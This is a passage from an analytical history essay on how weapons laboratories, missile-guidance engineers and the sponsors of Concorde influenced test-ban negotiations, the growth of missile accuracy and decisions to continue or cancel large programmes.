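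DeWitt says the laboratories "prevailed" in 1963. He relies partly on Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy, wanted a complete ban himself, and later described how leading weapons scientists tried to block it. In *The Test Ban Challenge*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, Burr (2010) instead blames the failure to reach a complete ban on disagreement with the Soviets over verification. The two explanations overlap, because the laboratories supplied some of the calculations that made verification look so hard.

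Those calculations were partly right. In 1982 two seismologists from outside the laboratories accepted that cavities could muffle an explosion, but thought that with 15 monitoring stations on Soviet soil, no one could hide more than two or three kilotons. Livermore's head of verification disagreed, saying that a 10-kiloton explosion could look like 0.2 kilotons. Even his figure was far below 300 kilotons.

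### Carter's treaty

Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 wanting to end all nuclear tests. An early obstacle was a Soviet demand to exempt "peaceful" explosions for engineering work, like those American scientists had once proposed for building a harbour in Alaska under Project Chariot. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, made a concession on this in November 1977, and American negotiators then persuaded the Soviet government to support a treaty of indefinite length.

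Burr's documents show the American side retreating from that treaty during 1978. By the spring, the laboratories and the heads of the armed services, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, were asking whether warheads would stay reliable without tests. Carter fell back to a five-year treaty. Energy Secretary James Schlesinger, the laboratory directors and the Joint Chiefs complained that he had left them out of that decision. The proposal then shrank to three years and allowed small nuclear experiments. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance questioned the need for experiments as large as some officials wanted, and suggested a vigorous programme of computer simulation and better quality checks instead.

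In the summer, Schlesinger took Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, to see Carter. Agnew was proud of the result, telling an interviewer in 1981 that "we influenced Carter with facts" and that Carter had therefore not introduced a treaty he had been planning. DeWitt writes that progress toward a treaty stopped after the visit.

That claim is too strong. In September 1978 Vance and Paul Warnke, the head of the arms control agency, reported that the Soviets were moving toward American positions on seismic stations and inspections. Carter told his national security adviser that he was inclined to go ahead with a three-year treaty. Agnew also had reason to overrate his influence, and he could not have known all the other advice Carter was getting. His remark shows only that he tried to stop the treaty and thought he had succeeded.

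The treaty had other powerful opponents:

- The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing so that the country could develop new weapons, and they preferred a limit of three to five kilotons to a complete ban.
- Officials still disagreed about whether they could detect small Soviet tests.
- Any treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Schlesinger and Harold Brown, the defence secretary, feared that a fight over testing would endanger SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces, which mattered much more to them.
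- Relations with Moscow got worse during 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the American negotiator Herbert York said, "all was lost".

Kincade, in *Banning nuclear tests*, also blames Carter, who in his view confused the public and never built a consensus for arms control.

These causes are hard to separate. Schlesinger warned of a confrontation with Congress partly because opponents there could cite the laboratory directors and the Joint Chiefs, so the directors' objections made it harder to get a treaty through the Senate. But if the directors had said nothing, the Joint Chiefs would still have objected and SALT II would still have come first. The directors probably didn't stop the treaty by themselves. The better evidence of their influence is that the proposed treaty went from indefinite to three years after complaints about reliability that they had helped to raise. They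 may also have slowed the negotiations. With less resistance at home, Carter might have finished a treaty before relations with Moscow collapsed, although there is no way to check this.

The weapons experts disagreed among themselves. In August 1978 three men from Los Alamos wrote to Carter that inspection and repair could keep warheads working without nuclear tests. They were Norris Bradbury, who had directed the laboratory for 25 years, Carson Mark, who had led its theoretical division for 26, and Richard Garwin, a long-standing consultant. They said it had been extremely rare for a problem found by inspection to require a nuclear test to resolve.

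A January 1993 report from the first Bush administration later gave Congress a very different impression. The report, included in the Senate hearing record *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997), found that about a third of the warhead designs fielded since 1958 had required tests to resolve problems that arose after deployment. The earlier statement counts problems and this one counts designs, so they could both be true. Both also depend on what "required" means, since a laboratory that is free to test will probably test a repair even when it could manage without.

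The letter is close to a test of whether a stake in research affects advice, because Bradbury and Mark knew the subject as well as anyone but no longer ran the programme. Their disagreement with the serving directors fits DeWitt's suspicion that the directors were defending their institutions. It doesn't settle the matter, because the Joint Chiefs agreed with the directors and were not paid by the laboratories.

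### DeWitt and Barker in 1983

Hugh DeWitt, a theoretical physicist, had worked at Livermore for 26 years when *Physics Today* published his attack on the laboratories' position. He wrote that Livermore had over 7,000 employees and a proposed budget of $584 million for fiscal 1984. He also quoted Major General William Hoover, who oversaw the weapons programme at the Department of Energy. Hoover had told a congressional subcommittee, half in fun, to think of itself as the board of a corporation with about 35,000 employees and a "product line" of warheads. He was asking for about 15 percent more research and development staff than a couple of years earlier, and for more underground tests.

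DeWitt thought that people whose livelihoods depended on weapons work would not stay neutral about a treaty that threatened it. He also argued that designers had made warheads so efficient and delicate that the laboratories doubted anyone could reproduce them reliably decades later without testing the copies. A ban looked dangerous because of design choices made by people who had never seriously expected one. DeWitt asked why the government had allowed this when a test ban had been its official goal for 20 years.

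If DeWitt was right, the laboratories had made testing harder to stop, even without lobbying anyone. This is close to lock-in, except that he thought the laboratories could design sturdier warheads fairly quickly if they had to. In 1982 his colleague Ray Kidder tried to get an independent answer on whether reliability required tests. He asked the University of California, which managed both design laboratories, to have its scientific advisory committee examine the question. After some months the university refused.

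Robert Barker, also of Livermore, wrote the opposing article, *Debate on a comprehensive nuclear weapons test ban* (Barker, 1983). He judged arms control proposals by whether they would reduce the number of weapons while preserving deterrence. In the closing paragraphs, printed alongside DeWitt's article, he argued that the people who design new warheads also judge whether old ones will work, and that they keep learning from nuclear tests where their calculations and experience have misled them. Without tests, he thought, confidence in their judgement would deservedly erode, even if the laboratories kept experienced staff.

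Barker's argument deserves an answer regardless of what his salary depended on. Experts who never find out when they are wrong do tend to become overconfident. But his argument implies that the country would have to keep testing for as long as it had nuclear weapons, so no test ban would ever be acceptable. DeWitt replied in a later letter that if the Soviets could design weapons that factories could reproduce dependably, Americans could too. Another correspondent, in Physics Today's *Test-ban debate*, objected that both men had assumed that warheads must be highly reliable. A country needs to be very sure that its warheads will work if it plans to strike first, but can accept more doubt if it only wants to deter an attack.

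### The X-ray laser, and what counts as use

DeWitt also worried about the X-ray laser, a weapon that barely existed. It would use a nuclear explosion to fire a burst of X-rays at missiles above the atmosphere. Teller and his Livermore colleague Lowell Wood reportedly met President Reagan in the summer of 1982 to promote it. They proposed spending $200 million a year on it and related systems. DeWitt expected cheap countermeasures to defeat the laser, and he thought testing it in space would probably break the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. His greatest concern was that development would take years, if not decades, and that a test ban would be impossible in the meantime. He wanted Congress to have outside scientists examine such projects before they could "attain their own momentum".

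The government funded research on the X-ray laser during the 1980s but never deployed one. Teller argued for it much as he had argued for clean bombs in 1957. He said both weapons would make people safer but needed more tests first, and neither was completed. A promising weapon can help a laboratory justify more tests for as long as officials believe in it, whether or not anyone finishes it.

Armed forces can use nuclear weapons by fielding them as a deterrent or by exploding them in a war. The laboratories pressed for tests and for new warheads that the armed forces would field. None of the accounts of 1957, 1978 or 1993 describes laboratory leaders urging anyone to fight a nuclear war. DeWitt disagreed with the laboratories' position, but he wrote that many colleagues at Livermore sincerely believed they were building bombs so that nobody would ever use them.

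He wasn't sure this explanation was complete, because Hoover's product line included smaller bombs for fighting tactical nuclear wars. Research could also make nuclear war more likely without anyone lobbying for it, since a commander might be more willing to use a bomb on a European battlefield if it left no fallout. Still, the laboratories' history is good evidence that a research constituency will press for a weapon to enter the arsenal, but almost no evidence that it will press for the weapon's use in war. That history is therefore only a loose guide to other technologies, most of which have no effect until someone uses them.

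### The meeting with O'Leary

By 1993 the laboratories were in a much weaker position. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and Moscow had declared a moratorium on tests. In 1992 Congress suspended American tests for nine months. It allowed up to 15 more tests for specific safety and reliability purposes, and required a complete halt by the end of September 1996 if other countries had stopped. President George H. W. Bush signed the law very reluctantly.

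In the spring of 1993, Hazel O'Leary, Clinton's new energy secretary, was asked to approve all 15 tests, six for Livermore, six for Los Alamos and three for Britain. She astonished her staff by saying that she needed to learn more first. The outsiders at the meeting that followed included the physicist Frank von Hippel and Kidder, who had retired from Livermore by then. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) describes the two of them questioning the technical case for the tests.

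The law made that case hard to prove. It required any safety test to involve adding a particular safety feature to an existing warhead. The only new feature the laboratories proposed was a chemical explosive for submarine missile warheads that was less likely to go off in an accident, and the Navy had already rejected it. The laboratories also did not seem to have specific doubts about any warhead's reliability.

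Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had advised the government on nuclear weapons for decades, wanted to go ahead with the tests because he thought they would help Clinton get a test ban through the Senate. He believed that the laboratory directors would testify in favor of ratification only if they got their tests first. The laboratories could influence policy in this way without asking for anything, because officials could foresee that the directors' opposition would hurt the chances of ratification.

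O'Leary was not convinced. Von Hippel recalls that Al Narath, the director of Sandia, then told her in effect that the laboratories could agree with her if she paid them as much for not testing as she had been paying them for testing.

This remark would be unusually direct evidence of what a research constituency wants, but von Hippel was recalling it 26 years later, gives the gist rather than a transcript, and had opposed the tests. Narath also ran the laboratory that designed electronics, which probably had less to lose from a ban than Los Alamos or Livermore. In 1997 Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, gave a more dignified account in a letter printed with the Senate hearing. He wrote that Los Alamos had favoured the 15 tests as preparation for a ban and that the Clinton administration had ruled them out for policy reasons.

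O'Leary still had to persuade Clinton. Most of the senior officials concerned, including the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the secretary of state, sided with the laboratories against her, but Clinton agreed with her and announced in July that the moratorium would continue. Schlesinger complained in a newspaper article that the government's national security and foreign policy departments had unanimously recommended new tests.

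The laboratories' arguments had changed less since 1978 than their circumstances had. Clinton and large majorities in Congress wanted a ban, and the Soviet Union no longer existed as a rival. O'Leary had also invited critics who knew enough to challenge the laboratories' experts. Von Hippel was aware that he knew little about warhead design, so he had suggested inviting Kidder.

### What the money bought

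The Stockpile Stewardship Program replaced nuclear tests with inspections, laboratory experiments and computer simulation. The idea was older than Narath's offer, to which von Hippel traces the programme's origin. Vance had suggested something similar in 1978, and Congress had asked in the late 1980s for a programme to make the stockpile less dependent on tests. Hecker says he told his staff to change their approach in 1992, right after Bush announced a pause in testing. Narath's talks with O'Leary could therefore explain, at most, how generous the programme became.

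It became very generous. Von Hippel joined the White House science office in September 1993 and found a National Security Council official enforcing a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons programme. The official's instructions were to give the laboratories great freedom in spending it. Each director named investments that he considered essential to his laboratory's support for a test ban:

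- **Los Alamos** wanted a machine that could film test implosions with X-rays from two angles.
- **Sandia** wanted a new complex for microsystems.
- **Livermore** wanted the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion set of 192 lasers that compress tiny pellets of hydrogen fuel until the atoms fuse.

Los Alamos and Livermore also bought much faster computers to simulate exploding warheads. They could check the simulations against laser experiments and against experiments that compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

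The Energy Department's spending on weapons fell after the Cold War until 1995, when the stewardship programme began and reversed the decline. By 2019 spending was well above Cold War levels after adjusting for inflation, although over the same period the number of operational warheads had fallen by about 80 percent and the laboratories had introduced no new designs. Von Hippel thinks it would be unfair to blame all the growth on stewardship. He also blames dysfunction in the agency that runs the weapons programme and, perhaps, the profit-seeking consortia that had taken over the laboratories.

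The National Ignition Facility also helped save Livermore, which some Clinton officials considered redundant. The government had another reason for keeping the laboratory open. *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, reports that O'Leary said the Defense Department wanted someone independent of Los Alamos to review the state of the warheads. This argument is reasonable, because a second opinion is worth more when warheads can't be tested, but it also served Livermore's interests.

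When von Hippel wrote in 2019, the facility had not reached its main goal of getting more energy from the fuel than the lasers put in. It did so in December 2022, when an experiment released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. Later experiments have released more. (The lasers draw far more electricity from the grid than they deliver as light, so this was a success for physics and not yet a source of power.)

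Achieving ignition showed that people who thought the facility would never work were wrong. It is less clear whether the stockpile needed ignition, since the laboratories had by then certified American warheads as safe and reliable for about 25 years without it. Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director, told the Senate in 1997 that roughly 85 percent of the facility's experiments would concern weapons physics. He expected about half of those to pursue ignition, partly as a demanding test of whether weapons scientists could predict complicated results. The facility may therefore have been useful well before it achieved ignition, but that is hard to measure.

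### What the directors said afterwards

By the Senate hearing in October 1997, the directors had changed their public position. Clinton had signed the test ban treaty the year before, and the Senate was considering whether to ratify it. Senator Jon Kyl, who opposed the treaty, asked Tarter in writing why Livermore had given up its long-held view that tests were essential. Tarter replied that the view had not fundamentally changed. He still doubted that anyone could certify an entirely new warhead without testing it, but Livermore's job was now to look after old warheads.

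Both directors said they had confidence in the stockpile, though Hecker admitted that his had declined somewhat since the last test, a decline he called manageable. Tarter worried most that the new programme might not get timely and sustained support. Hecker said his staff had been discouraged in 1995, when some of the best were leaving, but were excited again now that they felt the government cared about their work.

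These letters offer plenty of support both for the suspicion that the government bought the directors' agreement and for the view that the directors were sincere, since a programme that replaces tests does need money and good scientists. Schlesinger gave the senators a third explanation. He said officials had never asked the laboratories how to get the most confidence in the stockpile, because the answer would have been to keep testing at low yields. Officials had instead asked how to do as well as possible without tests, and the laboratories had answered that question.

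Barker, who had worked in the Pentagon for much of the 1980s and was now an assistant to Tarter, also testified, but on his own behalf. He praised the stewardship programme and wanted the government to fund it fully, yet he still said that the country should resume regular tests. If the laboratories had earlier opposed a test ban only because of money, someone in his position would probably have dropped that opposition once the money was secure. Evidently, some opponents of a ban believed what they were saying.

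Despite the money, the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Burr calls the laboratories' support for it lukewarm at best. But Republican opponents also doubted that anyone could verify the treaty, and Kyl had quietly lined up votes against it in advance, so the defeat does not by itself confirm Drell's fear about offending the directors.

The directors' technical worries now look overstated. For years the laboratories wanted to design "reliable replacement warheads" with more margin for error, arguing that nobody could maintain the existing warheads indefinitely without tests. According to von Hippel, most people in the weapons establishment had concluded by 2008 that they understood the existing designs well enough to maintain them indefinitely without tests. Engineers had also increased the margins by adding more of the hydrogen gas that boosts the first stage of the explosion.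 Bradbury, Mark and Garwin had been right that the country could keep a reliable stockpile without tests, although they had not suggested that it would take a programme this expensive.

### The testing debate since 2025

President Trump reopened the question on 30 October 2025 by announcing on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He cited other countries' testing programmes as the reason and mentioned no problem with American warheads. Three days later Chris Wright, the energy secretary, whose department owns the laboratories, said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions.

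The public pressure for explosive tests came mainly from politicians and former officials. Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for them in 2024. Brandon Williams, Trump's choice to run the agency that oversees the laboratories, told senators in April 2025 that he would not advise explosive testing. His answer was consistent with the laboratories' yearly assessments, which had found no need for a test. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in 2020 and of muffling its explosions to avoid detection. Before 1963, warnings about this kind of cheating had come from the laboratories.

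The directors did not publicly campaign for tests in 2025 as Agnew and Batzel had in 1978, although they may have given different advice in private. They had less reason to campaign because the government had been paying for the alternative to testing for three decades, and they had better evidence that the alternative worked. Either factor could explain their restraint, so it is not evidence that one mattered more than the other.

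## How missile guidance became more accurate

During the Cold War, the weapons laboratories defended nuclear tests that the government was already paying for. Missile guidance engineers started from a weaker position, because they first had to persuade the armed forces that their proposals were possible and worth having. They succeeded so well that steady improvement in accuracy came to seem automatic.

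In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie followed American guidance systems through a succession of missiles, interviewing the people who had built and bought them and comparing their accounts with documents. He concluded that accuracy improved because particular people and organisations worked to improve it, and that nothing about the technology made this inevitable.

Engineers can explain in interviews why they rejected a design or whom they had to win over, which can't be learned from the finished missile. But their accounts are poor evidence of what would have happened if someone else had been in charge. The people MacKenzie interviewed knew how things had turned out, and they had reasons to remember their own part as important. Much of the paperwork was also still secret.

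### Steering without outside signals

Inertial guidance lets a missile track its own movement without radio signals from the ground. The missile contains a platform that can turn freely. Gyroscopes on the platform sense any rotation, and small motors correct it, so the platform keeps pointing the same way while the missile turns around it. Accelerometers measure acceleration in each direction. A computer adds up the acceleration over time to get the missile's velocity, and adds up the velocity to get its position.

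Small measurement errors therefore grow during flight. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount *e*, after time *t* the computed velocity is wrong by *e* × *t* and the computed position by ½ × *e* × *t*². A long-range missile burns its engines for only a few minutes, and its warhead coasts the rest of the way. A sideways velocity error of half a metre per second when the engines stop can make the warhead land several hundred metres off target.

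The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. Hattis, in *How Doc Draper Became the Father of Inertial Guidance*, gives a radius of about 2 nautical miles for the guidance system of the first Polaris, the Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile, and about 0.5 for the system that followed. *The US Fleet Ballistic Missile system*, the opening chapter of Spinardi's interview-based history of the Navy's missiles (1994), puts Trident warheads within about a hundred yards of their targets.

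If the errors scatter evenly in all directions in the usual bell-curve pattern, the chance of landing within a distance *r* of the target is

1 − 2^(−(*r* / *CEP*)²),

where *CEP* is the circular error probable. The table applies this formula to two invented targets, a missile silo that survives unless the warhead lands within 500 metres and a city that the warhead destroys from anywhere within 5 kilometres. It ignores differences between the warheads and treats Spinardi's hundred yards as the radius for Trident.

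| Missile | Radius for half the warheads | Chance of destroying the silo | Chance of destroying the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Polaris (1960) | 3,700 m | 1% | 72% |
| Longer-range Polaris (1962) | 930 m | 18% | over 99% |
| Trident II (1990) | 90 m | over 99% | over 99% |

By 1962 the Navy's missiles were accurate enough to destroy cities. The main military reason to make them more accurate was to destroy small, hardened targets such as silos and command bunkers. The reach of a blast grows only with the cube root of the bomb's power, so against such targets, halving the miss distance helps as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful. Some people did not want accurate missiles because a country that can destroy its enemy's missiles in their silos has a reason to strike first.

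### Draper and his students

Charles Stark Draper did more than anyone else to get inertial guidance funded. He had a psychology degree from Stanford and had failed an army flying course before he began teaching aircraft instruments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). There he built up what became the Instrumentation Laboratory. Hattis, who works at the laboratory's successor, writes as an admirer, but his account contains the best evidence of how Draper found his customers.

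In 1940 Draper and his students, some of them military officers, started work on a gyroscopic gunsight for shooting at aircraft. They had a shoebox-sized prototype within one academic year. Neither the American government nor industry wanted it at first, because both thought the gunsights already in production were good enough. Naval officers studying under Draper advised the Navy to try it anyway. It did so well against targets towed by aeroplanes that the government ordered the Sperry company to produce it, and manufacturers eventually made about 100,000.

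In 1944 Draper began discussing a self-contained navigation system with Leighton Davis, a former graduate student of his who was by then at the Army's armament laboratory at Wright Field. A contract followed in 1945 for a bombing system that would be off by no more than two miles after ten hours of flight. The government's requirement for this kind of accuracy thus came out of discussions between Draper, the supplier, and Davis, his former student and now his customer.

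Draper's former students could judge his work better than most officials could, and the gunsight had passed a fair test, so this need not have been favouritism. But an inventor without friends in the military might never have got a test.

The physicist George Gamow, who sat on an Air Force scientific panel, thought the military was wasting its money. He cited Einstein's point that nobody inside a closed box can tell acceleration from gravity, and argued that instruments in the box therefore could not determine where it was going. Koch and Chanoch (2011) recount in *Inventing Accuracy*, a student paper on MacKenzie's book, that Draper then arranged a classified conference on the question and invited Gamow along with the other groups the Air Force was funding. Gamow stayed away, people took his absence as an admission that he was wrong, and the funding continued.

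Draper silenced his critics through engineering as well as political skill, although Koch and Chanoch conclude that his word alone was enough. The problem Gamow raised can be solved by calculating the pull of gravity at the navigator's approximate position on Earth and subtracting it. One of Draper's students, Walter Wrigley, had worked out much of the theory in a 1941 dissertation. A 4,000-pound system, checked by sightings of the Sun and stars, made successful test flights in 1949. In February 1953 a purely inertial system steered a B-29 bomber from Massachusetts to Los Angeles on autopilot, and Draper's team presented the results at a symposium the following day.

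Draper's reputation mattered because the Air Force had to fund years of work before anyone could fly a working system. Someone with an equally good theory but without his reputation might have run out of money before then.

The laboratory then applied its skills to missiles, much as BASF's chemists had moved from ammonia to petrol. As early as 1945, it had told the government that an automated version of its bombing system might eventually be used in guided missiles. It began work on ballistic missiles in 1953 and later designed guidance for the Air Force's Thor and the Navy's Polaris. In 1961 it won the first contract of the Apollo moon programme, soon after Draper had met NASA's leaders, one of whom was another of his former students.

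Draper's main competitor in missiles was radio guidance, in which ground stations track the missile and send it corrections. According to Koch and Chanoch, people considered radio more accurate, and the graduates of Draper's MIT programme, whom MacKenzie called the "guidance mafia", replied that accuracy was not very important. American plans at the time called for one enormous attack on the Soviet Union, so a miss of a mile or two hardly mattered. Draper later sold his systems on the promise of greater accuracy.

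An interest group would change its arguments in this way, but so would honest engineers who first feared that an enemy could jam the radio and later found that their own method could be made very precise. It is more telling that Draper promised accuracy, and argued that the country needed it, before he was sure he could deliver it. Koch and Chanoch add that he used his influence to keep money away from navigation by the stars. If so, he did not block the method permanently, since the Navy's Trident missiles correct their course by sighting a star.

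### A prophecy that fulfils itself

Economists call a persistent pattern of change, such as the steady growth in computer speed, a "technological trajectory." Some describe these trajectories as natural. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) objects that calling them natural suggests a thrown stone, which needs a person to start it but only physics to keep it going. He thinks a technological trajectory is a self-fulfilling prophecy that continues partly because people believe it will.

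MacKenzie's clearest example is supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed on how fast these machines would improve, for example by a factor of ten every five years. The designer of one machine, the ETA10, told MacKenzie that he had simply decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told the designer to expect chips about four times as fast, so he used multiple processors to make up the remaining factor of 2.5. Competitors reasoned similarly, so speeds rose at about the rate they had predicted.

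Managers could also use the prediction to hold designers back, by judging what was realistic from the expected rate of improvement. A more ambitious machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail.

According to MacKenzie, missile accuracy is a simpler case because the prediction that it would improve influenced even people who disliked the prospect. Some of them thought accurate missiles would make a first strike tempting. But they assumed that accuracy would improve whatever they did and that no arms control agreement could stop it, so they did not oppose it, which made it easier to achieve.

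MacKenzie also describes a trajectory in sociological terms, as an institution. It lasts because people develop interests in its continuing and because they plan on the assumption that it will. This revises the idea of momentum he took from Hughes. MacKenzie agrees that persistent patterns of change have momentum, but "never momentum *of its own*". He doesn't claim that belief in a technology is enough to make it succeed. Many confident predictions fail, and he says it would be foolish to deny that the physical world affects which ones come true.

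A research constituency changes a decision by pressing for what it wants. The expectation that a technology will succeed can also change a decision, even without any pressure, because opponents who think they have already lost don't contest it. Both happened with missile guidance, since the engineers who promised accuracy also helped to convince everyone else that it was coming. But little opposition to a technology is not evidence of a strong lobby behind it.

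A weakness of the theory is that almost any lasting trend can be explained afterwards by saying that people believed in it. Testing the theory requires cases in which the physics was the same but the institutions were different.

### Services, countries and airlines

The closest comparison is between the Air Force and the Navy, which served the same government and faced the same enemy. The Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet missiles and bomber bases, and it pursued accuracy early. The Navy office responsible for Polaris saw its missiles mainly as a means of retaliation and for years accepted less accuracy. The Navy had no missile designed to destroy hardened targets until Trident II entered service in 1990.

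Draper's laboratory designed the guidance for all the Navy's submarine-launched ballistic missiles and also contributed to Air Force missiles such as Titan and Peacekeeper, so the difference between the services cannot have come only from its engineers' skills or their eagerness to sell. The difference was partly physical. Unlike a fixed silo, a submarine has to work out its own position and motion before it can aim, and any error carries over to the missile's guidance. To deal with this, the laboratory built separate inertial navigators for submarines and first tested them at sea in 1954. The Navy's priorities also help explain the delay, because the problem was easier to solve if the Navy wanted to solve it.

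Soviet missiles also became more accurate, but they tended to lag behind American ones and compensated with larger warheads. (By the cube-root rule, a missile that typically misses by twice the distance needs a warhead eight times as powerful to be as effective.) Downes, in *Response 9*, a commentary on the book, notes that MacKenzie offered several possible explanations for Soviet engineers' approach to guidance, including some beyond economic or technical constraints. The Soviets may have had different priorities.

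This comparison is the least informative. MacKenzie knew much more about the American engineers than about the Soviet ones. And although the two countries designed their missiles differently, both sought greater accuracy. They may have had the same military need, or each may have expected the other to improve.

Airlines also bought inertial navigators, which work on the same principles as missile guidance and became standard on long-range aircraft. But airlines had little use for more accuracy, because an airliner that arrives within a few miles of its destination can find the runway by other means. They wanted navigators that cost less and rarely broke down, so manufacturers competed on cost and reliability, and the accuracy of their navigators more or less levelled off.

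Civil navigation still went through what its engineers regarded as a revolution. The new gyroscopes detected rotation with laser light instead of a spinning wheel, and by the early 1990s all but one of the major manufacturers had committed heavily to them. So when civil accuracy stopped improving, engineers still had ideas, but they had turned to other problems because their customers would pay to have those solved.

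### Whether strategy explains the trend

The comparisons show that accuracy doesn't improve by itself, but not that Draper and people like him were the reason it improved. A simpler explanation is that the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened silos, American planners wanted to be able to destroy them, and only very accurate warheads could do it. This would explain why the Air Force moved first, since destroying missiles was its mission, and why airlines lost interest, since they didn't need that much accuracy. In *From Polaris to Trident*, Spinardi calls the general idea the "politics-in-command" view, in which governments assess what their security requires in relation to other states and develop weapons to meet those needs.

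MacKenzie argues that the people who could meet the requirement also helped create it. Koch and Chanoch report his argument that nuclear strategy became a way to justify missiles the services were building anyway. The Navy wanted missiles partly to remain important. Downes quotes MacKenzie as writing that most of the people involved did not spend their working days worrying about "Armageddon, or even the Russians". They worried about winning their next contract and keeping rivals out of their area of work.

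Downes also describes an expert on guidance that combined gyroscopes with star sightings, who felt that "I could provide it, so I should provide it". Jamieson feared this attitude, but the expert's superior disagreed with him, which shows that someone in the hierarchy could resist it.

The wish to destroy silos can't explain how the work began or the first large improvement in accuracy. Draper's 1945 contract for a bombing system came well before anyone had a missile in a silo, and the more accurate Polaris first flew in February 1962, before the Soviets had many missiles in silos. The wish to destroy silos explains later improvements much better, because reducing the error from half a mile to a hundred yards was difficult and expensive and had little military purpose except to destroy hardened targets.

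Even then, the strategic requirement did not follow simply from the facts about Soviet forces. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, describes how the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s made Americans feel increasingly vulnerable, a fear he considers mistaken. A mistaken fear can still lead to a sincere demand for better missiles. This supports MacKenzie's emphasis on belief, but it is not evidence that guidance engineers created that belief.

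MacKenzie's history establishes that Draper's laboratory got inertial guidance funded sooner than it otherwise would have been, helped it beat radio guidance, and had a precise technology ready when planners decided they wanted to destroy silos. The planners would probably have wanted to do so even without Draper. Spinardi, who studied the Navy's side of the same history, concluded that the technology was neither completely out of control nor very much under control.

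Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, complains that MacKenzie frees readers from determinism but leaves them stuck in relativism. If technical facts can never be separated from politics, readers have no clear reason to trust MacKenzie's own facts. The complaint is fair insofar as MacKenzie's method cannot measure how much each cause contributed. It matters less for his central claim, which requires only that people made choices about accuracy. Even the accuracy figures were open to dispute, because nobody had fired these missiles at the Soviet Union. Loukissas reports that people used this uncertainty to argue for bombers, for larger warheads and for cancelling the MX missile (later renamed Peacekeeper).

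### How a trajectory stops

If a trajectory lasts because people have interests in it and expect it to continue, it should stop when they no longer do. MacKenzie thought improvements in missile accuracy could stop in this way. He described guidance engineering as an ordinary business of budgets and contracts, partly to show that governments could change it. A government could stop paying for better gyroscopes, or agree with its rivals to limit the test flights that engineers need to improve them.

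This can happen even when the organisations survive. The laboratory separated from MIT in 1973, after student protests during the Vietnam War had put its military work at risk, and according to Hattis its early concern was to survive financially. It survived as Draper, and Seapower, a magazine about the American sea services, reports that it has built the guidance for every Navy submarine-launched ballistic missile since the programme began. The U.S. Navy has also kept the programme going since the 1950s. Yet the missile is still Trident II, with upgrades to extend its life, and maintaining it has given the laboratory and the Navy more than three decades of work.

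MacKenzie later extended the argument in a chapter of *Knowing Machines*, written with Spinardi, on whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Weapons designers learn much of what they know by working alongside experienced colleagues, and they never write it all down. If a generation of them retired without training successors, later engineers would still have the published physics but would have to work out much of the rest again.

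## Large engineering programs that continued and that were cancelled

The weapons laboratories and the Navy's missile programme both survived, so their histories show how supporters defend a programme but not how often well-defended programmes end anyway. Supersonic airliners allow a better comparison. In the 1960s Britain and France set out to build Concorde together, while the United States planned a larger and faster airliner. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but Congress stopped the American project in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. Both projects had large budgets, powerful sponsors and thousands of workers, and neither was likely to make money.

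### The Concorde treaty

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde on 29 November 1962. The *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (UK Government, 1963) has seven short articles, none of which covers how either country could leave. The two countries would share the work, the spending and the proceeds equally, and the agreement took effect the day they signed it.

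Prime Minister Harold Macmillan hoped that technological links with France would help Britain join the Common Market. According to FlightGlobal, he had so little confidence in the French that he insisted on a "no-cancellation" clause. The published treaty contains neither such a clause nor a right to withdraw. A minister later confirmed to Parliament that there was no break clause (Hansard, 1973).

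This omission mattered when the Labour government elected in October 1964 inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit and the Treasury wanted to cancel Concorde. According to *A Treaty too Far?*, a history of the dispute, the government then discovered that the agreement was a full international treaty, not a commercial contract. A country that withdrew might have to pay heavy penalties, so some argued that cancelling would probably cost more than continuing. By mid-November, ministers were saying that they had only asked France for an urgent review (Hansard, 1964).

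A penalty for leaving is a future cost, so that reasoning is not an example of the sunk-cost error. The project was also only two years old, so Britain had little past spending to justify. The treaty had made Concorde hard to stop almost from the start. But nobody found out how large the penalty would have been, and people who wanted to keep Concorde had a reason to exaggerate it.

### The choice in 1974

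Labour returned to power in March 1974, and Tony Benn, the industry secretary, published figures that previous governments had kept secret (Hansard, 1974). The two countries expected to spend £1,070 million on development and recover none of it. Britain had already spent about three-quarters of its half. The table gives the government's estimates of what each choice would cost Britain over the next four years, including £90 million of investment by British Airways if production continued.

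| Choice | Net cost to Britain |
|---|---|
| Stop production | £80 million |
| Finish the 16 aircraft already authorised | £205–245 million |
| Build 19, with larger fuel tanks | £220–290 million |
| Build four a year and develop an improved version | £390–490 million |
| Follow the manufacturers' full plan | £385–515 million |

Finishing the 16 aircraft would therefore cost £125–165 million more than stopping. The true gap was probably wider, because the estimates left out interest and any operating losses at British Airways, which expected Concorde to worsen its results. But the £80 million estimate for stopping covered contracts, redundancy and unemployment payments, with no listed allowance for compensating France. The 1964 argument for continuing still held only if France could have won more than about £125 million in damages.

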